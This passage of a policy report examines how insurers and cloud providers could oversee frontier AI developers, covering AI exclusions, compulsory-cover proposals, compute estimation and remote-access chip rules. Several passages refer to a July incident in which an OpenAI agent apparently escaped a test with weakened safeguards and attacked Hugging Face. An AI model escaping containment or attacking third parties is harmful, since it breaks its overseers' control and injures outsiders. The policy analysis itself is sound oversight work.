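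Insurers' most distinctive contribution may be helping to make INPO membership hard to avoid. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Only one insurer, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this coverage to American operators. It requires its members to belong to INPO, which inspects their plants.

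### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers had a better chance than nuclear insurers to learn from experience, because they had many customers, frequent claims and a fairly well-known list of precautions. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore found little sign that insurers' questionnaires and requirements had made customers much more secure, partly because a company could switch to an insurer that asked for less. Woods and Moore saw more value in the experts insurers provided after an attack.

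In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff treat this record as a warning for AI. As Trout describes their argument, cyber insurers struggled to judge the security of individual companies, so premiums depended heavily on facts anyone can check, such as a company's size and industry. A company that improved its security might see little change in its premium. Such pricing is close to the flat fee that Michigan's tank owners paid before 1995.

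Cyber insurance was still profitable. The NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims, below the 40 to 60 per cent that insurers typically aim for. Trout reasonably concludes that they priced the risk fairly well overall. But an insurer can profit without making its customers safer, by charging high enough premiums and excluding the worst losses.

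Cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers responded with higher prices and stricter conditions, such as requiring multi-factor authentication. Losses as a share of premiums later fell back to their earlier level. The stricter conditions may have prevented some attacks, but higher premiums would have lowered that share even if the conditions had prevented none.

Trout blames much of the surge on the coronavirus pandemic, which cyber insurers hadn't expected to affect them. Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well. He concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with poor data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it.

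### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in this market for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). When underwriters set the price, they considered how well a company was run and even tried to judge its managers' character. But after selling a policy, they did almost nothing to monitor managers or improve their conduct.

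Baker and Griffith argue that managers, who choose the policy and pay for it with shareholders' money, don't want their insurer to supervise them. An insurer that insisted on supervising them would probably lose their business to a competitor. The interviews are good evidence of what insurers do, but they can't show how many lawsuits better monitoring would have prevented.

The same difficulty could arise in AI, because a developer's executives would choose its insurer too. Shareholders have a financial interest in how their company is run and can sometimes replace its managers, but third parties whom an AI model might harm have no say in the choice of insurer.

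### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Loss history | What an inspector can measure | Companies to influence | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Thousands of leaks a year | Age, material, past leaks | Tens of thousands of sites | The owner, neighbours, people who drink the water |
| Boilers | Frequent explosions | Corrosion and pressure | Thousands of factories | The owner, workers, neighbours |
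| Electrical products | Frequent fires | Performance in laboratory tests | Thousands of manufacturers | Owners and occupants of buildings |
| Cars | Millions of crashes a year | Performance in crash tests | A few dozen manufacturers | Drivers, passengers, pedestrians |
| Nuclear power | One major US accident | Equipment and operators' performance | The operators of about 95 reactors | The operator and the public nearby |
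| Hacking | Many attacks, changing methods | Some security controls | Very many businesses | The company and its customers |
| Managers' conduct | Regular lawsuits | Little beyond accounts and records | Thousands of companies | Mainly shareholders |
| Frontier AI | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Security controls and some model behaviour | A handful of developers | Possibly anyone |

Fuel tank insurers could estimate the chance of a leak from a tank's age and material, which were easy to check. An AI insurer has no comparable indicators for a model, because nobody knows which test results predict a catastrophe. It could still check whether a test environment is properly isolated from the internet, or who can copy a model. An insurer would therefore probably be better at preventing an escape like the one in July than at judging whether a model is safe to release.

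An insurer of frontier AI would resemble the nuclear pool more than the tank insurers, because it would have few customers to inspect and few claims to learn from. If the insurer and the developers both missed a danger, the insurer would have no other source of warning, much like the cyber insurers before the pandemic.

Frontier developers also have less to lose from their own accidents than most of these companies. A leaking tank could make a gas station impossible to sell, and a reactor accident could destroy the operator's plant. OpenAI still had its models after the attack on Hugging Face, so an insurer's interest in preventing such attacks would depend on how often victims sue and win.

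In some respects, even the nuclear comparison makes AI look easier to regulate than it is. Regulators controlled the prices many nuclear operators could charge, so those operators had little to gain from taking risks, whereas an AI developer that launches first may gain billions. Utilities could also replace nuclear power with coal or gas, which made the threat of an industry-wide shutdown credible. Businesses that rely on AI might not give it up after an accident at one laboratory, and developers would then have less reason to police one another.

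## The cover AI developers can buy, and proposals to make it compulsory

An insurer can supervise only the developers that buy cover from it, and at the end of 2026 little cover was available to them. Most AI insurance instead concerns the hospitals, builders, law firms and shops that use AI tools and want to know whether their ordinary business policies will pay when a tool causes a loss.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

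Most of these policies don't mention AI. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor, and it would often pay whether an employee or a chatbot was at fault. Insurers call this silent cover, because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

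Silent cover can easily lead to a dispute when there is a claim. An insurer that covers professional mistakes might argue that relying on an AI tool's answer is not a professional service, as National Law Review points out. Insurers also can't charge properly for a risk they haven't acknowledged. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had the same problem with hacking, and in 2019 ordered its members to state in each policy whether it covered hacking. CSIS recommends a similar rule for AI.

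Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most US commercial insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms.

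| Form | Losses it excludes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

Insurers generally file such forms with state regulators before using them. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026). Each record covers one state, so one insurer's form can appear dozens of times. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have filed, and cites a report that state commissioners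 had approved over 80 per cent of the requests.

The count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for instance, can use the exclusions but has said it has no current plans to. But where an insurer does attach CG 40 47, a builder who used an AI tool for just one estimate on an otherwise conventional job might find a later claim excluded. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed its own broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the builder could lose cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint.

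In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. He later said that AI is often one part of a familiar risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Marsh makes money by finding cover for clients, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it also places enough business to make insurers reconsider, and its threat may do more to limit exclusions than the state commissioners have.

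AI claims so far give insurers little reason to rush. Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, says AI would not yet rank among its top 20 causes of loss. It is tracking cases that could cost the whole industry around $100 million, including accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Allianz warns that reported losses understate the problem, because insurers record many AI losses under headings such as hacking or product liability. Still, insurers appear to be excluding AI mainly because of what it might cost them later.

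### What a developer can buy

Developers also have ordinary business insurance, but the policies written specifically for AI have low limits. The table gives the limits that CSIS and Hindustan Times report.

| Cover | What it pays for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | An AI system's poor performance, false output or breach of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model that performs worse than the insurer and customer agreed | Up to $50 million |
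| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses involving AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's own cover, arranged by Aon | "Emerging AI risks" | Up to $300 million, as reported in October 2025 |

The first three are mainly for companies that deploy AI or sell products built on it. OpenAI is the only frontier developer whose amount of cover is known, and that amount would pay for a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It is also far below the $20 billion that Trout thought any one company could buy, though his figure is for risks that insurers understand well, such as property damage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

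Besides warning that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, Anthropic's registration statement says that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review. Companies list risks generously in these documents because investors can sue over omissions, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic tried to buy more cover and failed. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist".

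Existing cover might not pay for an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, distinguishes the victim's insurance from the developer's. A typical hacking policy pays the victim for unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer's own hacking policy would not automatically pay for an attack that its agent launched on someone else. The developer's cover for professional errors might pay, but generally only if the victim alleged that the developer itself had done something wrong.

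Newer policies that expressly cover AI can have gaps too. Some cover a model only if the customer has listed it and is using it for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could rule out nearly any large language model. Both kinds of policy might not cover an agent that breaks out of a test, because it isn't doing its declared job and its behaviour is hard to explain.

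A developer may still want a small policy because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company and accepted some of the risk. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to a rough audit. But an insurer that can lose only $50 million has limited reason to search thoroughly for a danger that could cause $50 billion in damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive may save the developer money or tax, but it adds no outside scrutiny because the developer owns the insurer.

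### Why one faulty model could produce thousands of claims

Insurers can usually rely on their customers' accidents happening at different times. A fire at one warehouse doesn't cause a fire at another across the country. But thousands of companies now use the same few AI models for tasks such as hiring, lending and medical advice, so one defect could harm all of those companies' customers in the same week.

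Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing the full amount in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. To be 99.5 per cent sure of meeting its claims, the standard in EU rules, it needs about $126 million. Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses depend on one AI model and that the only danger is a defect that would hit them all at once. The insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs $10 billion to meet the same standard.

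If investors want 10 per cent a year on the money they put at risk, the insurer must charge each business about $10,200 for $1 million of cover against a 1 per cent risk when losses are independent, and about $100,000 when they all happen together. Few businesses would pay $100,000 for that cover.

Insurers normally solve this kind of problem by pooling more customers, because random variation in their losses partly cancels out. With 20,000 businesses instead of 10,000, premiums double but the variation in independent losses grows by only about 40 per cent. But if one defect can hit every customer, the worst loss also doubles, to $20 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can't spread the loss either if every insurer's customers use the same model.

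In practice, companies use several models, and a defect would affect them differently. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not the thousands of simultaneous claims that might follow a failure in a widely used model. The nearest precedent is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024. Trout cites estimates that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums barely moved. Insurers can therefore survive some correlated losses. But CrowdStrike's customers soon knew something was wrong, whereas a model could give subtly bad advice for months before anyone noticed.

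The developer's own insurer is better protected, because the policy limit caps what it pays however many people sue. Most of the cost would fall on the developer's customers and their insurers. An insurer that pays a customer's claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but only on the terms the customer agreed to. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS, though OpenAI does protect customers against some copyright claims. So if a customer paying $20,000 a year loses $1 million because of the model, the developer might owe only $20,000. The customers' insurers therefore have a strong reason to care how safe the model is, but almost no way to make the developer care.

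### AIUC-1, a standard tied to cover

AIUC has tried to build those means into its insurance. It insures only companies that hold a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Outside evaluators check each company against the standard every quarter, whereas cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires. AIUC's best-known policyholder is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and voice agents and took out its policy in February 2026.

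Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, make the commercial argument for the standard in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Large customers often won't buy from a small AI supplier that lacks insurance, so, they argue, the supplier has to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get cover and win the contract. They compare this with Microsoft's promise in 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, which OpenAI, Adobe and others matched within months.

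There is little public evidence that AIUC-1 has changed anyone's conduct. ElevenLabs' certificate shows that the company met the requirements, but not that it had to change anything to meet them, and careful companies are probably the most willing to be tested. Better evidence would be a list of faults that companies fixed in order to pass, or lower losses at certified companies than at similar uncertified ones. AIUC may have such data, but a product barely two years old is unlikely to have had many claims.

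AIUC-1 also does more to protect an agent's users than to protect other people. The founders' argument depends on what business customers demand, and those customers worry about leaked data and wrong answers. They have less reason to ask how the developer of the underlying model contains it during tests. The standard could therefore make voice agents more reliable without preventing another attack like the one in July.

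### Whether directors' insurance could enforce the White House accord

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who serves on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary accord. The internal controls the accord calls for may lead employees to report safety problems in writing. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks argued that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny executives directors' and officers' cover.

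The idea is clever because it targets people whom a company's wealth doesn't fully protect. An executive who ignored a written warning and then lost his insurance might have to pay his own lawyers. Insurers commonly ask applicants about problems that could lead to claims, and they can contest a policy if an applicant answered falsely, so ignoring a warning could have consequences years later.

Sacks's suggestion could also discourage reports. If executives can lose their cover because of a written warning, they have a reason to keep warnings oral, or to define a "safety issue" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. The threat of losing cover also works only after someone sues. Baker and Griffith found that these insurers hardly monitor managers once they have sold a policy, and Sacks's suggestion wouldn't change that. The threat has no force if the policy already excludes AI, as some directors'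 policies now do, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

### Four proposals for larger cover

The market could grow without government help. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and specialised cover will follow, as it did for hacking. New products give their argument some support. Cowbell, for instance, will sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy for AI agents from January 2027. But the argument applies better to businesses that use AI than to frontier developers. Hacking cover took about 20 years to mature, and a developer has little reason to pay for cover against a catastrophe whose losses would mostly fall on others.

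The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has therefore called on governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear power. Trout and the law professor Gabriel Weil have worked out versions of that idea. Weil's is in his July 2026 essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sketches how to pay for larger losses. It comes from a coalition that includes AIUC, Aon, other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

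| Proposal | Who pays | Up to what amount | Who monitors | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate | Each frontier developer, through premiums | About $2 billion or more per developer | One specialised insurer | Losses above the limit, and everyday harms |
| Weil's insurer as verifier | Each developer, through premiums | A legal minimum; Weil gives no figure | The insurer, or evaluators it hires | The most extreme catastrophes |
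| Shared residual liability | All frontier developers, after an accident | Low tens of billions in the coalition's sketch | Developers, which have a stake in each other's care | Losses above the pool, or above what developers can pay |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, once private layers run out | Whatever the legislature sets | Nobody, unless the law adds conditions | Losses above the cap or outside the legal definition |

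These proposals can fit together as layers. CSIS, drawing on the coalition's figures, describes a scheme in which private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would backstop both.

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would achieve almost nothing. If the law made thousands of companies carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the easy business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the remaining risks only as claims came in. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their captives. He instead proposes a mandate only for the few frontier developers, covering only named catastrophes, such as attacks on infrastructure and harm from biological or chemical weapons. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes, captives would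 not count, and the insurer would need a strong credit rating.

He expects ordinary insurers to refuse. He concludes from conversations with them that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that hardly any would go much past $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they didn't, threaten to make insurers cover them jointly through what American law calls a joint underwriting association. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from them, as nuclear operators lend staff to their own safety programmes.

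At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could easily pay that, and a 20 per cent discount would be worth $40 million, far more than the $1.3 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping a test. Discounts would do less to prevent the worst accidents. Halving a 1 per cent risk of a $100 billion accident would reduce an insurer's expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $10 million a year, so the insurer would be unlikely to offer a large discount for a precaution that costs $300 million.

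A mutual would also be financially fragile at first. Five members each paying $200 million a year would contribute $1 billion, half the cost of one full claim. They would have to put in capital at the start or buy reinsurance, and reinsurers could then demand their own inspections.

Weil would make insurers the verifiers of AI developers' safety. A verifier whom developers choose and pay has reason to be lenient, but an insurer loses money if it clears a dangerous company. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay claims, neither of which requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. The policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights publicly, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard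 to evaluate would pay more for cover, which Weil regards as a tax on secrecy.

Weil accepts that this fails for extreme risks, because the insurer may also be unable to pay the full damages. An insurer with $10 billion of capital loses $10 billion whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $2 trillion, so its premium doesn't reflect the difference. He would make insurers publish their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He thinks Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

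**Shared residual liability.** Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) and Weil's essay draw on the nuclear scheme in which every operator pays after an accident at any reactor. Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one of them runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of the $100 billion accident. That developer can pay victims only $20 billion by itself, but if the other four must cover the rest, victims are compensated in full. The precaution that costs $300 million and halves the risk then saves the careless developer $100 million a year in expected losses and its four rivals a combined $400 million. No developer would pay for the precaution alone, but together they would save more than it costs.

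The developers would still have to agree on who pays, and competition law might make such talks awkward. If an accident costs $10 billion and the developer that caused it can pay, it should pay all of it. Splitting the bill equally five ways from the first dollar would cut its share to $2 billion and weaken its incentive to be careful. "Residual" liability avoids this by making the others pay only after that developer's money runs out. But an accident bad enough to bankrupt one developer might also wreck demand for AI and leave the others unable to pay.

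The United States created a **government backstop** for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government shares insured losses with insurers up to $100 billion a year. The coalition warns that this programme is in practice a subsidy and has made insured parties less careful. For this reason, CSIS prefers to use public money for losses that exceed what an industry pool can cover. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare an AI backstop but not activate it until there is enough data on losses to set the amounts.

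The law would have to define which AI failures count and who decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the attack was an act of war excluded by Merck's policies. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and they settled only in January 2024. A nuclear accident is easier to define because the locations of reactors are known. An AI failure might appear as bad decisions at thousands of companies, some of which would have made bad decisions without the AI.

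A backstop by itself would not make anyone more careful, and it could make developers less careful if they expected it to rescue them. The government could instead charge developers for the protection and set safety conditions for receiving it. Trout sees promise in this but thinks officials would need new methods to set the price.

### Whether the proposals survive their objections

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, and insurers' evidence is getting worse in some respects. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

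Weil replies that insurers have never waited for perfect data. They covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and it can set that price high. This is a good answer to the claim that insurance is impossible, but the nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because Congress had to limit operators' liability before insurers would take part. A high price also does little to reward care unless it falls when a developer behaves well. Trout argues more modestly that an insurer that can't price precautions can still require them. That would work for security controls, but not for a model's hidden tendencies, because nobody knows what precautions to require.

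Weil describes catastrophes that are too large to insure as "the most formidable hurdle", but he argues that precautions against insurable losses also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones. The July attack involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and the same failures could lead to something much worse. An insurer that forced OpenAI to fix them to avoid paying a $50 million claim would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

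The argument is convincing for escapes and stolen models, where small accidents and large ones have similar causes. It is weaker for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Such a model may cause no small claims before the first enormous one, so an insurer with a $2 billion limit would have little experience of such claims and would bear only a small part of the loss. Weil also proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on insurance, in which courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. The developer would face a large bill while it could still pay. Judges would have to estimate how close the disaster came, which is nearly as hard as pricing the risk in advance.

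Another worry is that insurers, once the law made them responsible for AI accidents, would lobby for weaker liability, because they save money when courts award less, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that juries and judges tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. The study is reassuring, but those reforms affected thousands of businesses and many insurers. If five of the richest companies in the world owned a single insurer, they might find it easier to agree on what to lobby for.

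Private supervision could also crowd out public supervision. If an insurer inspects the laboratories, legislators may decide that the state doesn't need inspectors, and the government would then never learn enough to notice when the insurer was wrong. Trout considers this a serious danger, but he points out that private rules sometimes help public ones, as when insurers lobbied for airbags. The threat of government action can also keep private supervisors strict. Both arguments hold only if the government can judge the insurer's work. California had no inspectors to send to OpenAI in 2026, so it would have to rely on an insurer's account of what happened inside the laboratory.

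## Cloud providers: checking customers, reporting and ending service

A cloud provider runs the machines that an AI developer uses and can turn them off, whereas an insurer has to ask the developer what it is doing.

Computing is easier to control than most of the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip can do only so much work at once. Heim and colleagues describe computing hardware as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide, and their owner can refuse a customer access and measure how much work the chips do. Training a large model also generally requires chips that are close together and joined by very fast connections, and few companies can build such clusters.

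A developer still needs computing power after training, because the model uses it to answer every customer request. Losing it would stop sales as well as research. Renting out chips also gives a supplier more control than selling them, because a cloud provider can end a rental whenever the contract allows, while a government may never recover a chip it has let leave the country.

### What a provider already knows

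Cloud providers already perform their security role more fully than any other. They guard their buildings, run firewalls, update the machines' built-in software and keep customers' systems apart. They also record when and from where each account connects. The developer remains responsible for its own code, staff and access rules. Heim and colleagues think this protects a careful developer against most opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers trying to steal a model. They suggest stricter security standards for any provider that can host frontier training. A provider could meet these without learning much more about its customers. But these measures protect the developer from intruders, and would not necessarily stop an attack that starts inside the developer's systems, like the one on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

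Keeping records would also require little new data. To bill a customer, a provider has to know its name, address and payment details, which hardware it rented and for how long. Many providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep a cluster running well, according to six interviews that Heim and colleagues conducted with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024. Providers would mainly need to link each large account to a legal entity and its ultimate owner, and to keep the records for a fixed period. Banks already investigate the owners of high-risk customers, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. Such investigations would be costly for millions of cloud customers but manageable for the few that can afford frontier training. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained or run the model.

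The provider would check a customer's statements against these records. If a developer said it was using 50,000 chips to answer customers' questions, the provider would look for signs of large-scale training, in which chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange a great deal of data with each other but little with the internet. Under the process Heim and colleagues sketch, a provider would list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model, identify everyone who rents it, and ask each customer to declare its purpose. Software would then classify the work, and staff would follow up any mismatch. The provider would have to start collecting the declarations, as well as labelled examples of different kinds of work to train the software.

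The software may produce too many false alarms. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing ten kinds of AI model, but researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves under tidy conditions. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, with software that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs. Roughly five in six flags would be wrong. The provider's staff could probably clear most of these with a few questions, but automatic reports to a regulator would be a bad idea.

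To check training data or safety tests, a provider would have to open the customer's files, which Heim and colleagues rule out as unacceptable. They hope to avoid this with confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip would produce proof that a certain program had run, without revealing anything else. A developer could then prove to its provider, or directly to a regulator, that it had run a promised test, though not that the test was any good. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have such protected areas, but in 2024 nobody had fully shown that the method worked for this purpose.

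Enforcement needs the least new technology, because providers can already close any account. They can also slow a customer's work, limit its access to chips, pause a job during an investigation, or refuse a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. To enforce public rules, they would need a reliable way to learn which developers had permission and which had broken a rule. But a provider generally can't switch off one dangerous model and leave a developer's other models running, because it can't tell them apart. Curl and Rozenshtein see this as a general problem with AI policy, in which rules become blunter the further up the supply chain they apply.

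### Estimating the size of a training run

A provider can estimate the computing that a customer has used by multiplying four numbers: the chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the customer actually achieves (the utilisation), and the time in seconds. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, the calculation is

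100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations on the third day and the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 after about 29 days.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its billing records, but it may have to guess how many operations each chip can perform per second and the utilisation rate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the estimate could double depending on which format the developer uses for training. At 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster would need 39 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Published estimates can be rough too. Heim and colleagues say that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but at 10¹⁵ operations a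 second, those inputs come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶. Counters on the chips would give a more precise figure, if the provider has access to them.

The total is only an upper limit for any one job on that cluster. If the customer had divided the 100 days equally among five experiments, each would have used about 7 × 10²⁵ operations and none would have passed California's threshold. The provider would need to classify the work to distinguish one large training run from several smaller jobs. The total could also be too low for a particular model, because the developer may have done part of the training elsewhere.

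Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, so the amount used helps officials decide which developers to examine. But even an exact figure doesn't show what a model can do, what it learned from, how it behaves or whether anyone tested it. Executive Order 14110 partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Once a model is in use, the amount of computing suggests how many copies are running and how fast, and so how widely a fault might spread.

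### Rules on cloud providers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed the most ambitious duties for cloud providers. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and report any that trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Critics objected that checking all foreign customers would invade privacy and drive business to other countries without stopping many hackers. The proposal also didn't cover American customers. Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report their own large training runs, but no cloud provider had to check those reports.

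The reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 and left in place, but the department does not appear to have completed the rule. California came close to imposing a duty that would have covered American developers. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers capable of training the most powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' computing promptly. SB 53 doesn't include these requirements.

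Since then, American lawmakers have concentrated on stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security license remote access to controlled technology, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the time, the bureau did not count cloud services as exports. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as access by a "foreign person", so it would not apply to an American developer.

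The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A separate House bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

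The bureau then acted without waiting for Congress. It avoided the doubt about cloud services by regulating the chips inside the data centres, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

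Under the rule, a data centre has to find out whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers, and the chip's seller is expected to keep records of those checks. If the data centre won't answer, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed can also need approval if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. The rule covers data centres that train models for restricted companies as well as those that rent them chips, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

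The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. It equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule shows that a government can make data centres check their customers in detail when it thinks national security is at stake. But the checks cover who the customer is, not how safely it trains its models, and the rule puts no safety duty on the clouds that serve OpenAI or Anthropic.

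| Measure | What it asks of providers | Which customers it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of January 2024 | Identity checks and reports of large training runs | Foreign customers | **Apparently never completed** |
| Remote Access Security Act | Licences for remote access, if the Commerce Department requires them | Foreign persons | **Proposed**; passed by the House only |
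| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Foreign adversaries | **Proposed** |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Ownership checks, and licences above a threshold | Companies based in China and other arms-embargoed places | **In force** since 19 November 2026 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cybersecurity measures and reports of serious incidents | All; the duty concerns the provider's own security | **In force** |

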